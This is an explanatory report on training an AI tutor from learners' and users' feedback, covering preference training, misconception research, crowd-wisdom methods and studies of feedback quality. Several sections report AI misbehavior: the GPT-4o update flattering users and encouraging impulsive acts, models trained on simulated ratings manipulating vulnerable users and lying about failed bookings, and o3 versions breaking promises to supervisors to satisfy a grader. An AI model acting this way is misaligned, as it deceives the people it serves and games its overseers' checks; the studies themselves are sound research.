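The contributor doesn't need to be very good at recognizing the correct explanation. Suppose 60 percent of the students' explanations are correct, 65 percent of the models' proposals are correct, and the mistakes are independent. Only the proposal is correct in 26 percent of cases, and only the original is correct in 21 percent. If students recognize the correct one 70 percent of the time, their choices repair 18 percent of the explanations and spoil 6 percent. Leaving aside the cap on replacements, 72 percent of the revised explanations are correct, more than in either original set.

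In all four pairings, this method improved the model more than DPO did. Retraining from scratch allows large changes without pushing a single model further and further toward what an unreliable judge likes. But the method needed the comparisons, and replacing examples without them lowered performance. When the comparisons were always correct, the repaired examples became about as accurate as a model trained on correct solutions, or more accurate.

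The researchers then repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 general instructions, and 30 seconds to a minute to compare two answers. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on this work, with two rounds of each method. This time DPO improved the model, quickly at first and then leveling off with a weak drift penalty, and slowly with a strong one. Label refinement produced faster and steadier gains.

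One worker, asked to explain "random forest," a machine-learning method, described it as a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. The college would be relying on comparisons to correct mistakes in this way. But Ye and colleagues say that comparing answers was fairly easy even under time pressure, and their results most resembled those they had obtained with poor examples and reliable comparisons. Time pressure also causes different mistakes from ignorance. A beginner who thinks that `b = a` makes a copy will probably still think so after another hour with the question.

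Label refinement would make explanations of the list bug less accurate. If 30 percent of the original explanations and 30 percent of the proposals are correct, and students choose the correct one only 30 percent of the time when just one is correct, one round lowers the share of correct explanations from 30 to about 22 percent.

The study also tested only DPO, so it doesn't show whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

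### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a public product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

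OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favor agreeable answers.

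A small calculation shows how adding a signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 points. At a β of 0.1, training then divides the odds of flattery by 20. If user ratings add 0.4 points, the answer gains 0.1 points overall, and training nearly triples the odds.

So OpenAI blames thumbs-up data only in part. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more bluntly that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the user ratings, which would be needed to measure how much they contributed.

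OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its automated tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. The user trial relied on the same kind of approval that had gone into the training, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. The college would have the same difficulty if it tested its tutor by asking students whether they liked it.

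### A few users can be enough

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a few bad ratings can matter even when most people rate sensibly, so mistakes don't always cancel out. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about harmful things they wanted to do, such as using drugs. Some gave a thumbs up when it encouraged them. In another setting, where users couldn't see that a booking had failed, the model learned to lie about it.

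Even when only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Ratings from the other 98 percent couldn't correct this behavior because they applied to different conversations.

The simulated backgrounds hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognize. But a student's misconception is often just as visible. A tutor trained on students' ratings could learn to agree with anyone who writes that `b` is a copy, but explain the bug correctly to the rest of the class. It would still get an excellent average rating and give a lecturer excellent answers.

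### Learning to aim at the score

Such a tutor would have learned to give the answer each audience rewards. It wouldn't have absorbed the misconception in the usual sense, since it could still give the right answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether reinforcement learning teaches models to aim at the score itself. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

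A model that aims for a high score and a model that does what its developers want behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty; in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then did a programming task. It first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the work only by breaking that promise.

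A version from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9 percent of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before reading any of the documents, so its behavior changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty.

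The same pattern appeared in style choices, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, while its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was strong on some programming tests and uncertain on others.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. They don't show that a tutor would learn to try to please its students, because the grader was an automated program and o3 wasn't trained on beginners' ratings. If a tutor did become more sensitive to its students' ratings, removing one misconception from the feedback wouldn't be enough, because the tutor would still look for whatever else its students rewarded.

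### Keeping mistakes from growing

The simplest remedy is a stronger drift penalty. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the effect of a 60–40 preference from a 58-fold change in the odds to a 1.5-fold change. But a stronger penalty weakens useful preferences just as much, and Ye and colleagues found that it left the model with the mistakes it had learned from its examples.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that applies only when an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the simplest case, where agreement scores 0.4 points too high, the penalty is 0.4 points. They prove that a penalty of the right size keeps sycophancy at its starting level while changing the result of RLHF as little as possible. They haven't tested this version, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting points for agreement reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, the college would have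 to know which of its students' beliefs were false. Without that knowledge, it would also penalize the tutor for agreeing with students who were right.

Another option is to clean the data, which can target known kinds of error. The corrected losses described earlier are a poor fit because they treat mistakes as random flips. Yeh and colleagues designed an automatic cleaning method based on their six sources of unreliability. With GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama 3 model trained on the cleaned comparisons won or tied 77 percent of the time against one trained on the original data. The share of outright wins may be much lower. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

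Horter and colleagues keep every comparison, but a language model estimates the probability that each choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reward model gives less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased. If there are three biased choices for every sound one, the sound choices outweigh the biased ones only when each counts more than three times as much. For example, one sound choice weighted at 0.9 outweighs three biased choices weighted at 0.2 each, which total 0.6. Giving all choices the same weight, at any level, left accuracy near 2 percent. Weighting them by suspected bias raised it to 67.6 percent, compared with 42.4 percent for the untrained model.

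The improvement depended on the judge's accuracy. The trained model's score rose by over 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, but barely changed for the four kinds on which the judge was close to guessing. The method also needed some correct answers, including 20 checked examples of each kind of bias, which the researchers used to reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong.

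Automated judges can also miss subtler problems. Williams and colleagues used language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned less obvious forms of manipulation. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

A good judge should be easy to find for an introductory programming course, since a capable language model can tell that a student who prefers the copying explanation is wrong. But a judge that reliable could label the explanations itself, so the college would no longer need students to say which ones are correct.

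## Do learners make the same mistakes?

Voting, discounting and preference training all work much better when mistakes are scattered than when learners share them. Education researchers have studied students' mistakes since at least the 1920s, mostly in arithmetic and physics, and their data show how often students make the same ones.

### Consistent mistakes that differ between students

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. So he added 2,975 and 1,828 and got 3,191. His teacher spent much of a school year thinking that his arithmetic mistakes were random. Because that sum came from a word problem, the teacher also concluded that he had trouble with word problems. Brown and colleagues found that students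 are very good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones.

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) explains where the wrong procedures come from. A student who has forgotten or never learned part of a method reaches a step that seems impossible, such as borrowing from a zero, and improvises instead of giving up. Students improvise in different ways, so the same subtraction can produce many wrong answers. For example, 306 − 187 is 119, but four of the faulty procedures in Brown and VanLehn's catalogue each give a different wrong answer.

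| What the student does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column | 281 |
| Changes the 0 to 9 but takes nothing from the 3 | 219 |
| Changes the 0 to 10 but takes nothing from the 3 | 229 |
| Skips the 0 and borrows from the 3 twice | 29 |

Each of these students would repeat their own kind of mistake on the next problem, but no two of them give the same answer to this one. A vote can therefore still remove mistakes that are systematic for each student, when those mistakes differ from one student to the next.

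Faulty procedures don't explain every mistake. In *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, Young and O'Shea (1981) analyzed more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds and found that simple changes to the correct procedure accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that weren't misremembered number facts. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, point out that programs built to diagnose subtraction errors had failed on about half of the children they analyzed. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, also describes students replacing one faulty procedure with another within a short time, which would make it harder for a college to estimate how each student errs.

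Some wrong answers are still far more common than others. McIntosh (2002) recorded children's answers to 27 − 9 (correct answer: 18). Of the 98 wrong answers from grades 3 and 4, 51 were either 17 or 19. In grades 5 and 6, those two answers made up 21 of the 65 wrong answers.

Gurung, Baral and colleagues (2023), in *How Common are Common Wrong Answers?*, looked at five years of middle-school mathematics on ASSISTments, an online homework platform. They found 1,045 problems with common wrong answers in at least two of those years, even though the students and teachers had changed. On one problem the right answer was 30, and 195 of the 298 wrong answers (65 percent) were −30. A majority vote would still have given the right answer, because 74 percent of students answered correctly and 17 percent answered −30.

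A common wrong answer may also be a slip rather than the result of a false belief. Selent, who studied the same platform, found that students who gave the most common wrong answers often corrected them quickly without help. For mistakes like these, a college could train its tutor on students' second attempts.

### When a misconception wins the vote

Mistakes about physics are more likely to come from a belief. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of how forces and motion work, and its wrong options match ideas that researchers had heard from students. *Concentration analysis* (Bao and Redish, 2001) reports the answers of 778 students, mostly future engineers, who took the test at the start of a university physics course. The table shows the results for six of the questions, in percent. The last column is the share of all wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option.

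| Question | Right answer | Most popular wrong option | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (Newton's third law) | 22 | 68 | 87 |
| 22 (force and motion) | 24 | 66 | 87 |
| 5 (force and motion) | 25 | 58 | 77 |
| 9 (force and motion) | 27 | 45 | 62 |
| 11 (Newton's third law) | 45 | 43 | 78 |
| 24 (several ideas combined) | 34 | at most 29 | at most 44 |

Under Newton's third law, two objects push on each other equally hard. The popular wrong answers to questions 13 and 11 fit the belief that the larger or more active object pushes harder. The popular wrong answers to the force and motion questions fit the belief that anything moving must have a force pushing it along.

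On question 24, two-thirds of the students were wrong, but their answers were spread over four options. Bao and Redish don't list the share for each option, but their measure of how concentrated the answers were implies that no wrong option drew more than about 29 percent of the students. Even if one drew that many, the right answer would win a vote among 1,000 such students about 98 percent of the time. Among 100 students it would win only about 70 percent of the time, because chance can easily erase a five-point lead in a group that small.

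On question 13, by contrast, the misconception leads by 46 points, so it would win nearly every vote even in a group of 100. A model that learned from these answers and always gave the most common one would be right on question 24 and wrong on question 13, although the students did badly on both.

Fewer than 40 percent of students answered correctly on nine of the test's 29 questions. On seven of those nine, more students chose a particular wrong option than the right answer. Such questions are probably less common in ordinary exercises, since the test's designers chose wrong options that would attract students. But the results show that a large majority of students can share a misconception. A class in which 70 percent misunderstand the list bug is hypothetical, but the real students were almost as one-sided on question 13.

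Popular wrong answers aren't necessarily close to correct either. *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (2019) discusses a question about a car that is slowing down as it rolls up a ramp. The total force on the car is constant and points down the ramp. The most common wrong answer, a decreasing force pointing up the ramp, had both the direction and the constancy wrong, while several less popular answers had one of them right.

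A semester of teaching sometimes changes which answer is most common. On question 22, students in Bao and Redish's traditionally taught classes improved from 27 to 40 percent correct, but 42 percent still chose the misconception. In classes that used tutorials developed from research on students' difficulties, the share choosing the right answer rose from 24 to 66 percent, and the share choosing the misconception fell to about 20. A model trained on feedback collected at the end of the course would have learned the wrong answer from the traditional classes and the right one from the tutorial classes.

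### Which students share a misconception

Complete beginners may be less of a problem than students who have learned a little. *Polarising questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Chrysostomou, Carleschi and colleagues, 2021) tested 353 first-year students in Johannesburg. On a question about circular motion, only 14 percent of the 187 students in the largest course chose the right answer, while 41 percent chose the most popular wrong one, which made up about half of all the wrong answers. On this question and two others, answers were more scattered in the less prepared classes, while students with stronger preparation or more physics teaching tended to split between the right answer and one that was mostly right but included a misconception.

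A larger dataset has a similar pattern. *Replicating analyses of item response curves using data from the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2021) covers 6,584 American students who took another test of mechanics. On one question, the most common wrong answer fit the idea that force is proportional to velocity. Students with middling overall scores were the most likely to choose it, probably because students who know almost nothing often guess, and holding a misconception takes some understanding of the question.

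If that is right, choosing somewhat better students as contributors could make a model's mistakes worse on some questions, even if those students are more accurate overall. *Transcendence* reports a comparable result in chess, where only the model trained on the strongest players failed to surpass the players it learned from.

Recruiting students from different backgrounds may not help much either. Eedi, a company that runs an online mathematics platform, matched 36,000 wrong options on 12,000 questions to the misconceptions behind them and collected more than four million answers. Eedi reported in *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?* that misconceptions were about equally common among girls and boys, and among students who did and didn't receive free school meals. Age did make a difference. Older students were less likely than younger ones to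 confuse squaring with doubling, but more likely to mix up x and y coordinates.

The same misconception can also affect several topics. Eedi found students taking the smaller number from the larger in whole-number subtraction, decimals and divisions written in scientific notation. A college that checked its tutor only on the topic where it first noticed a misconception could miss it in other topics.

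*Language-Independent Conceptual "Bugs" in Novice Programming* (Pea, 1986) describes three misconceptions that beginners have in any programming language. They may think that different lines of a program can be active at the same time, that a program has goals and can look ahead, or that the computer knows what the programmer meant. Pea suggests that all three come from an intuition that the computer interprets instructions intelligently, as a person would. Beginners who have never met could easily share that intuition. But these categories don't show how many beginners will make the same mistake on a given program, so a college would have to measure that on its own exercises.

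### Judging a classmate's work

Students who can't produce a right answer might still recognize one. Many courses rely on this when they have students write practice questions and explanations for one another and then review them. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (Khosravi, Denny and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on such courses. Much of what students write is good enough to help their classmates learn, but poor material makes learning less efficient. Instructors can't check everything by hand, so the paper proposes using AI to make peer review more reliable and to direct instructors to the items that most need their attention.

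Students seem to write better material when they choose to write it. In one large online course that Khosravi and colleagues describe, students wrote better questions when writing them was voluntary, but fewer than 10 percent volunteered. This fits with selection, in which people contribute mostly where they are strong. Relying on volunteers would suit an online course with thousands of students better than a class of 30.

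Peer review is most likely to fail when reviewers share the author's misconception, and peer-grading models can't correct for that. If the students who took the Force Concept Inventory reviewed explanations of question 13 and approved only those that matched their own answers, the popular wrong explanation would get 68 percent approval and the correct one 22 percent. The real result could be better, because a clear explanation might change some reviewers' minds. But a student who believes that the larger object pushes harder will see no reason to reject an explanation that says so.

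### Asking students what their classmates will say

Most people in one experiment said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, although the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to get the right answer from such a group without knowing which members to trust. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of what percentage of other people will give each answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

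People who answered "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, while those who answered "no" expected to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predicted a large majority for "yes." The actual majority was smaller than the average prediction, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Giving more weight to confident people wouldn't have worked, because the two groups were about equally confident.

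To see why this should work in general, suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 percent would if it weren't. People know these two figures but aren't sure which case they are in, so they predict that between 60 and 90 percent will say yes. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual figure is 60 percent. This is below the average prediction, so the method picks "no". Prelec and colleagues prove that the method always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence, provided the group is very large and everyone reasons perfectly about what others know.

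In the list-bug example, suppose the 70 percent of students who think that `b = a` makes a copy predict that 90 percent of their classmates will say so. The other 30 percent know better but also know that the mistake is common, and they predict 80 percent. The average prediction is

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 percent

Only 70 percent say that it makes a copy. The other 30 percent give the right answer, which is surprisingly popular because its share is higher than the predicted 13 percent.

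Now suppose the students who understand lists think the answer is obvious and predict that only 10 percent of the class will get it wrong. The average prediction falls to 66 percent. The actual 70 percent is now higher than predicted, so the method chooses the misconception. For the method to choose the right answer with these numbers, the students who are right must predict, on average, that at least 24 percent of the class will be wrong. So some students must both know the answer and realize that many others don't. Students who used to make the mistake, or whose lecturer warned them about it, are probably the most likely to realize this.

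Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, and it made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. It worked best when students at MIT and Princeton judged whether each state's largest city was its capital, cutting errors by 48 percent. On true-or-false trivia questions, it cut errors by only 14 percent. People's average predictions on most of the trivia were close to 50–50, so the method could rarely overturn the majority.

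In the other tests, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10 percent of the time. Most people assumed that an unfamiliar work was cheap, and the vote counted that assumption once for each person who made it. The surprisingly popular method accepted that a work was expensive once about 25 percent of people said so.

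A college could add the prediction question to its exercises, though it would need many students to answer the same ones. The method can fail on easy questions. If 90 percent of the class spots a missing colon, but students predict on average that 95 percent will, the wrong answer has 10 percent support against a predicted 5 percent, so the method chooses it. Real students might make such predictions, though perfect reasoners never would. The method is therefore safer on questions where the college already suspects a misconception. It also can't help when nobody in the class knows the right answer because, as Prelec and colleagues acknowledge, the group's information limits what the method can find.

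## Can learners tell which help is good?

When a student gives the tutor's explanation a thumbs up, the college could take it to mean that the explanation is correct, that the student learned something, that the program now works, or only that the student liked the answer. Students can see whether their program works, but they would already have to understand lists to know whether the explanation is correct. A reaction is useful for training only if the person giving it could judge what the college takes it to mean.

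### Learning every night from users

Kongsilp tested models that kept learning from their own work for weeks or months. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone, and the 127 runs lasted up to a year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The runs differed mainly in which judge they used.

In most runs, the smaller model worked as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online store. It read a request, searched the store, and either bought something or ran out of steps. A simulated shopper then reacted. Before training, the model scored about 13 out of 100 on requests it never practiced. The table shows average scores after 14 days in the first experiment.

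| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The shopper's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing from the shopper | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse. On day 7 they averaged 55 without the shopper's words and 45 with them. Kongsilp let five runs with the shopper's words continue for a year, and their average score fell from a peak of 52 to 5. A single run that learned from true outcomes for a year finished at 61.

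The fifth judge was a separate small model that read the shopper's reaction but never saw the purchase. Its first version worked fairly well with shoppers who said plainly whether they were satisfied. Kongsilp then made the shoppers behave more like people, which included thanking the assistant after a failure. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The assistant bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the judge gave that reaction its top score, with 92 percent confidence. In three of the five runs with this judge, the assistant learned from one to three such failures on the first night, scored 3 or less the next day, and never recovered.

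A third version first checked whether the reaction clearly judged the result. With this check, it mistook 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8 percent. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up. The other four then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90 percent of their lessons were real successes. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used true outcomes. Kongsilp didn't test whether having fewer lessons caused the decline.

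Across 97 runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts among their first two weeks' lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Part of this is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost nothing but failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs that used the separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

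A programming tutor might not collapse so easily. The shopping assistant mostly learned to complete purchases. It bought something on 19 percent of test requests before training and on 99 percent after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but its purchases matched the requests no better. A few examples of giving up may be enough to undo such a simple habit. The shoppers were also simulations that Kongsilp designed, and the third judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the polite give-up that the second judge had misjudged. Larger models may be better at judging their own work, but these experiments didn't test that.

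### Thanks from people who can't see the result

The shoppers in WebShop always knew whether they had received the right product. In a final experiment, Kongsilp removed that advantage by using τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. A customer can therefore thank the assistant for canceling a flight that is still booked.

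The judge correctly identified customers' clear and sincere thanks, but only 20 percent of the conversations it accepted as lessons had ended in success. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23 to 4 percent.

Training on true outcomes also lowered that share, to 13 percent. About three-quarters of those lessons involved airlines, and the model got worse at helping with phone plans, which it never practiced. The comparison is clearest on the airline tasks, where the model completed 35 percent after learning from true outcomes and 2 percent after learning from customers' reactions. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

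The value of a customer's thanks depended on the task. Before any training, the judge found approval in 50 percent of successful retail conversations and 6 percent of failed ones, so approval was good evidence of success. Even so, if an assistant completes only one retail task in five, the share of approved conversations that are failures is

(0.8 × 0.06) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.06) ≈ 32 percent

In the airline tasks, the judge found approval in 6 percent of successful conversations and 30 percent of failed ones. Some of these tasks require the assistant to refuse what the customer wants, which may be why approval was so rare in successful conversations.

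Much like the airline customers, beginners who thank the tutor for explaining the list bug can't tell whether the explanation is correct.

### Feeling that you have learned

Even students who can't judge an explanation might be able to tell whether they are learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided each course into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In each class, one group heard a polished lecture while the other tried to solve the problems in small teams before the instructor explained the solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, and both received the same handouts and solutions.

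At the end of each class, the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class." They then took a 12-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials. Students in the active classes rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than students in the lectures did, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test.

If both measures follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the lecture would report more learning than one from the active class about 65 percent of the time, but would score lower on the test about 63 percent of the time. If a college used such reports to compare two styles of tutoring, a reward model would score the lecturing style 0.64 points higher. At a β of 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of lecturing by nearly 600. Students comparing two short explanations might choose differently,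 but the example shows how training on students' sincere reports of learning could lead a tutor to use a style that teaches them less.

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to effort. Working through a problem is harder than following a fluent solution, and students took the difficulty as a sign that they were learning less. The instructor gave a full solution after each problem, but in interviews described in The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, some students called the active classes "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors.

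The students also rated their learning before they took the test, so they had to judge mostly by how the class had felt. A college could ask for the rating after a test, though the experiment doesn't show how much that would help. The test came right after the class, so it measured what students had just understood, not what they would remember weeks later.

Some other classes, though not all, have produced similar ratings. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in classes with little. The survey compared existing classes, which may have differed in other ways.

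By contrast, medical students in a randomized trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, felt that they learned more in the active sessions. The paper suggests that people who have already completed a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning, or that the different subject matter may explain the result. Within the trial, however, students with stronger academic records didn't respond differently from the rest. If experience does improve these judgments, colleges have the least reason to trust beginners' sense of how much they have learned.

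### Rating a whole course

Students who rate an instructor at the end of a course have had months to judge the teaching instead of an hour. Researchers test these ratings by comparing sections of the same course that have different instructors but the same final exam. If students can tell who teaches well, sections with higher-rated instructors should have higher exam scores.

An influential 1981 review found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings of instructors and student achievement. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) argue in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* that small studies inflated this figure. With only five course sections, a correlation must be about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. One five-section study in the earlier reviews found a correlation of 0.90, and another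 found −0.80. Larger studies usually found much weaker correlations, such as 0.17 across 31 sections of an English course.

A 2009 review had found that the average correlation between ratings and exam scores fell from 0.33 to 0.13 when larger studies counted for more. When Uttl and colleagues adjusted the 1981 data for the effect of small studies, the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in exam scores that ratings could predict, which is about 18 percent at 0.43, 7 percent at 0.27 and 2 percent at 0.13. Uttl and colleagues' own analysis of all the available studies found no significant relationship.

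These results are weak evidence about whether a student can spot a bad explanation. An average rating for a semester reflects workload, grades and whether students liked the instructor, as well as clarity. If instructors on the same course differ little in how much their students learn, even ratings from perceptive students won't correlate strongly with exam scores. The results are more relevant to a college that plans to compare two versions of its tutor by their average ratings. OpenAI relied on a similar measure when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o after users in a trial liked it.

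### What students call helpful

Ratings of a programming tutor's individual messages are closer to the feedback the college would collect. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 10,235 submissions to an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, an AI tutor sent written feedback. The paper compares two versions of the tutor, used in different years. Both ran on GPT-4, but the second looked for likely misconceptions from a list instructors had written.

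Students could rate each message from 1 (misleading or wrong) to 5 (helped them fix everything), and they rated about 3,900. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 as "helpful." They then had another language model examine the quality of each message and how the student's next submission used it.

Students were more likely to rate a message helpful when they acted on it. The odds of a helpful rating were about 1.5 times as high when every sentence of a message influenced the student's next submission as when the student ignored its advice completely. The odds were higher by another factor of 1.2 when students correctly applied all the advice they used, compared with none of it. Messages that offered useful guidance had 1.4 times the odds of those that didn't. Messages that correctly identified a mistake had about 40 percent lower odds than those that didn't, after the researchers controlled for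 guidance and everything else they measured. Niousha and colleagues interpret this as a preference for advice on the next step over a diagnosis alone.

All these measures together barely predicted the ratings. The full statistical model improved on a constant guess by 0.0064, on a scale where zero means no improvement. The researchers emphasize how students used the feedback, but a model based only on that (0.0047) did about as badly as one based only on the quality of the messages (0.0048). Much of what makes a student click "helpful" must be something these measures didn't capture, perhaps how hard the problem was or what the student already knew.

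A student can also use a message to fix a program without learning anything. When the first tutor revealed an answer, students correctly applied 68 percent of the advice they used, compared with 51 percent when it didn't. For the second tutor, the figures were 79 and 53 percent. The researchers suspect that students copied the revealed answers, so they don't treat successful edits as learning, and they use helpfulness ratings only to measure how students experience the feedback. They recommend testing students later, without the tutor's feedback, to find out what they learned.

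In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared students' ratings of feedback with their next attempt at the question. They gave 321 Japanese high school students multiple-choice biology questions and used GPT-5 to write feedback for every answer in advance. The feedback came in six styles, none of which was supposed to give away the answer. After a wrong answer, students read the feedback, rated it and tried again.

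For the most part, students liked the feedback styles that worked. Plain feedback led to the highest share of correct second attempts, about 64 percent, and was among the three best-rated styles on all six criteria. Feedback that introduced advanced material helped less and got lower ratings. Praise and encouragement also helped less, and students were less likely to trust them. This is some evidence against assuming that students will reward flattery. However, more than half of the encouraging messages lacked concrete advice about what to revise, so students may have disliked the missing advice rather than the praise.

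The exception was feedback with revision steps and checklists. Students rated it among the top three styles on four of the six criteria, but it led to fewer correct second attempts than plain feedback did. A checklist may seem useful because it tells students what to do, even if it doesn't help them see why their answer was wrong. Furuhashi and colleagues caution that the feedback that works best for immediate correction may not be best for long-term understanding, which they didn't measure.

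Students may judge a general policy better than a single message. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 secondary school students in China about what an AI mathematics tutor should do when a student is stuck. Two-thirds wanted hints so that they could keep thinking, and only 3 percent wanted the answer. About half preferred a tutor that starts with small hints and gradually gives more help. These are stated preferences, and the same students might still copy an answer the night before a deadline. But a college could let its students choose a hints-first policy, then keep to it even when a message that reveals the answer would get a better rating.

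### What reactions in real conversations contain

Ordinary users have one advantage over beginners in a course, because they often ask for something they can check or at least recognize. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used users' reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, to build a reward model without paying anyone to compare answers. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent gave no clear verdict on the previous answer, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. A language model found and classified the usable reactions, which produced 186,000 examples at four levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction.

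Their eight-billion-parameter reward model did especially well on a test of choosing a correct answer over a wrong one with a more attractive style. It was right 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models, some of which were much larger. The researchers attribute this to real users complaining about long, polished answers that are wrong. On another standard test, which covers chat, reasoning and safety, the model scored lower than most of the conventional ones.

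The reactions were also useful for training. The researchers had a Llama 3.1 model write several answers to each question and trained it to prefer the one that the new reward model scored highest. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 83.6 to 87.9 percent, and its average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Reward models were better when the researchers drew the same number of examples from ten times as many users. This is what we would expect if different users make different mistakes, which then cancel out.

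One kind of mistake did not cancel out. Users sometimes complained when ChatGPT had correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 of these complaints, only 0.3 percent of the data. With the correction, a four-billion-parameter version preferred the proper refusal in 90.4 percent of test cases, compared with 28.5 percent without it. But the corrected version was worse at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request, at 72 percent compared with 97. A few hundred labels had changed how readily the model refused both harmful and harmless requests. The researchers could find the bad labels because a language model can recognize a justified refusal without asking the user.

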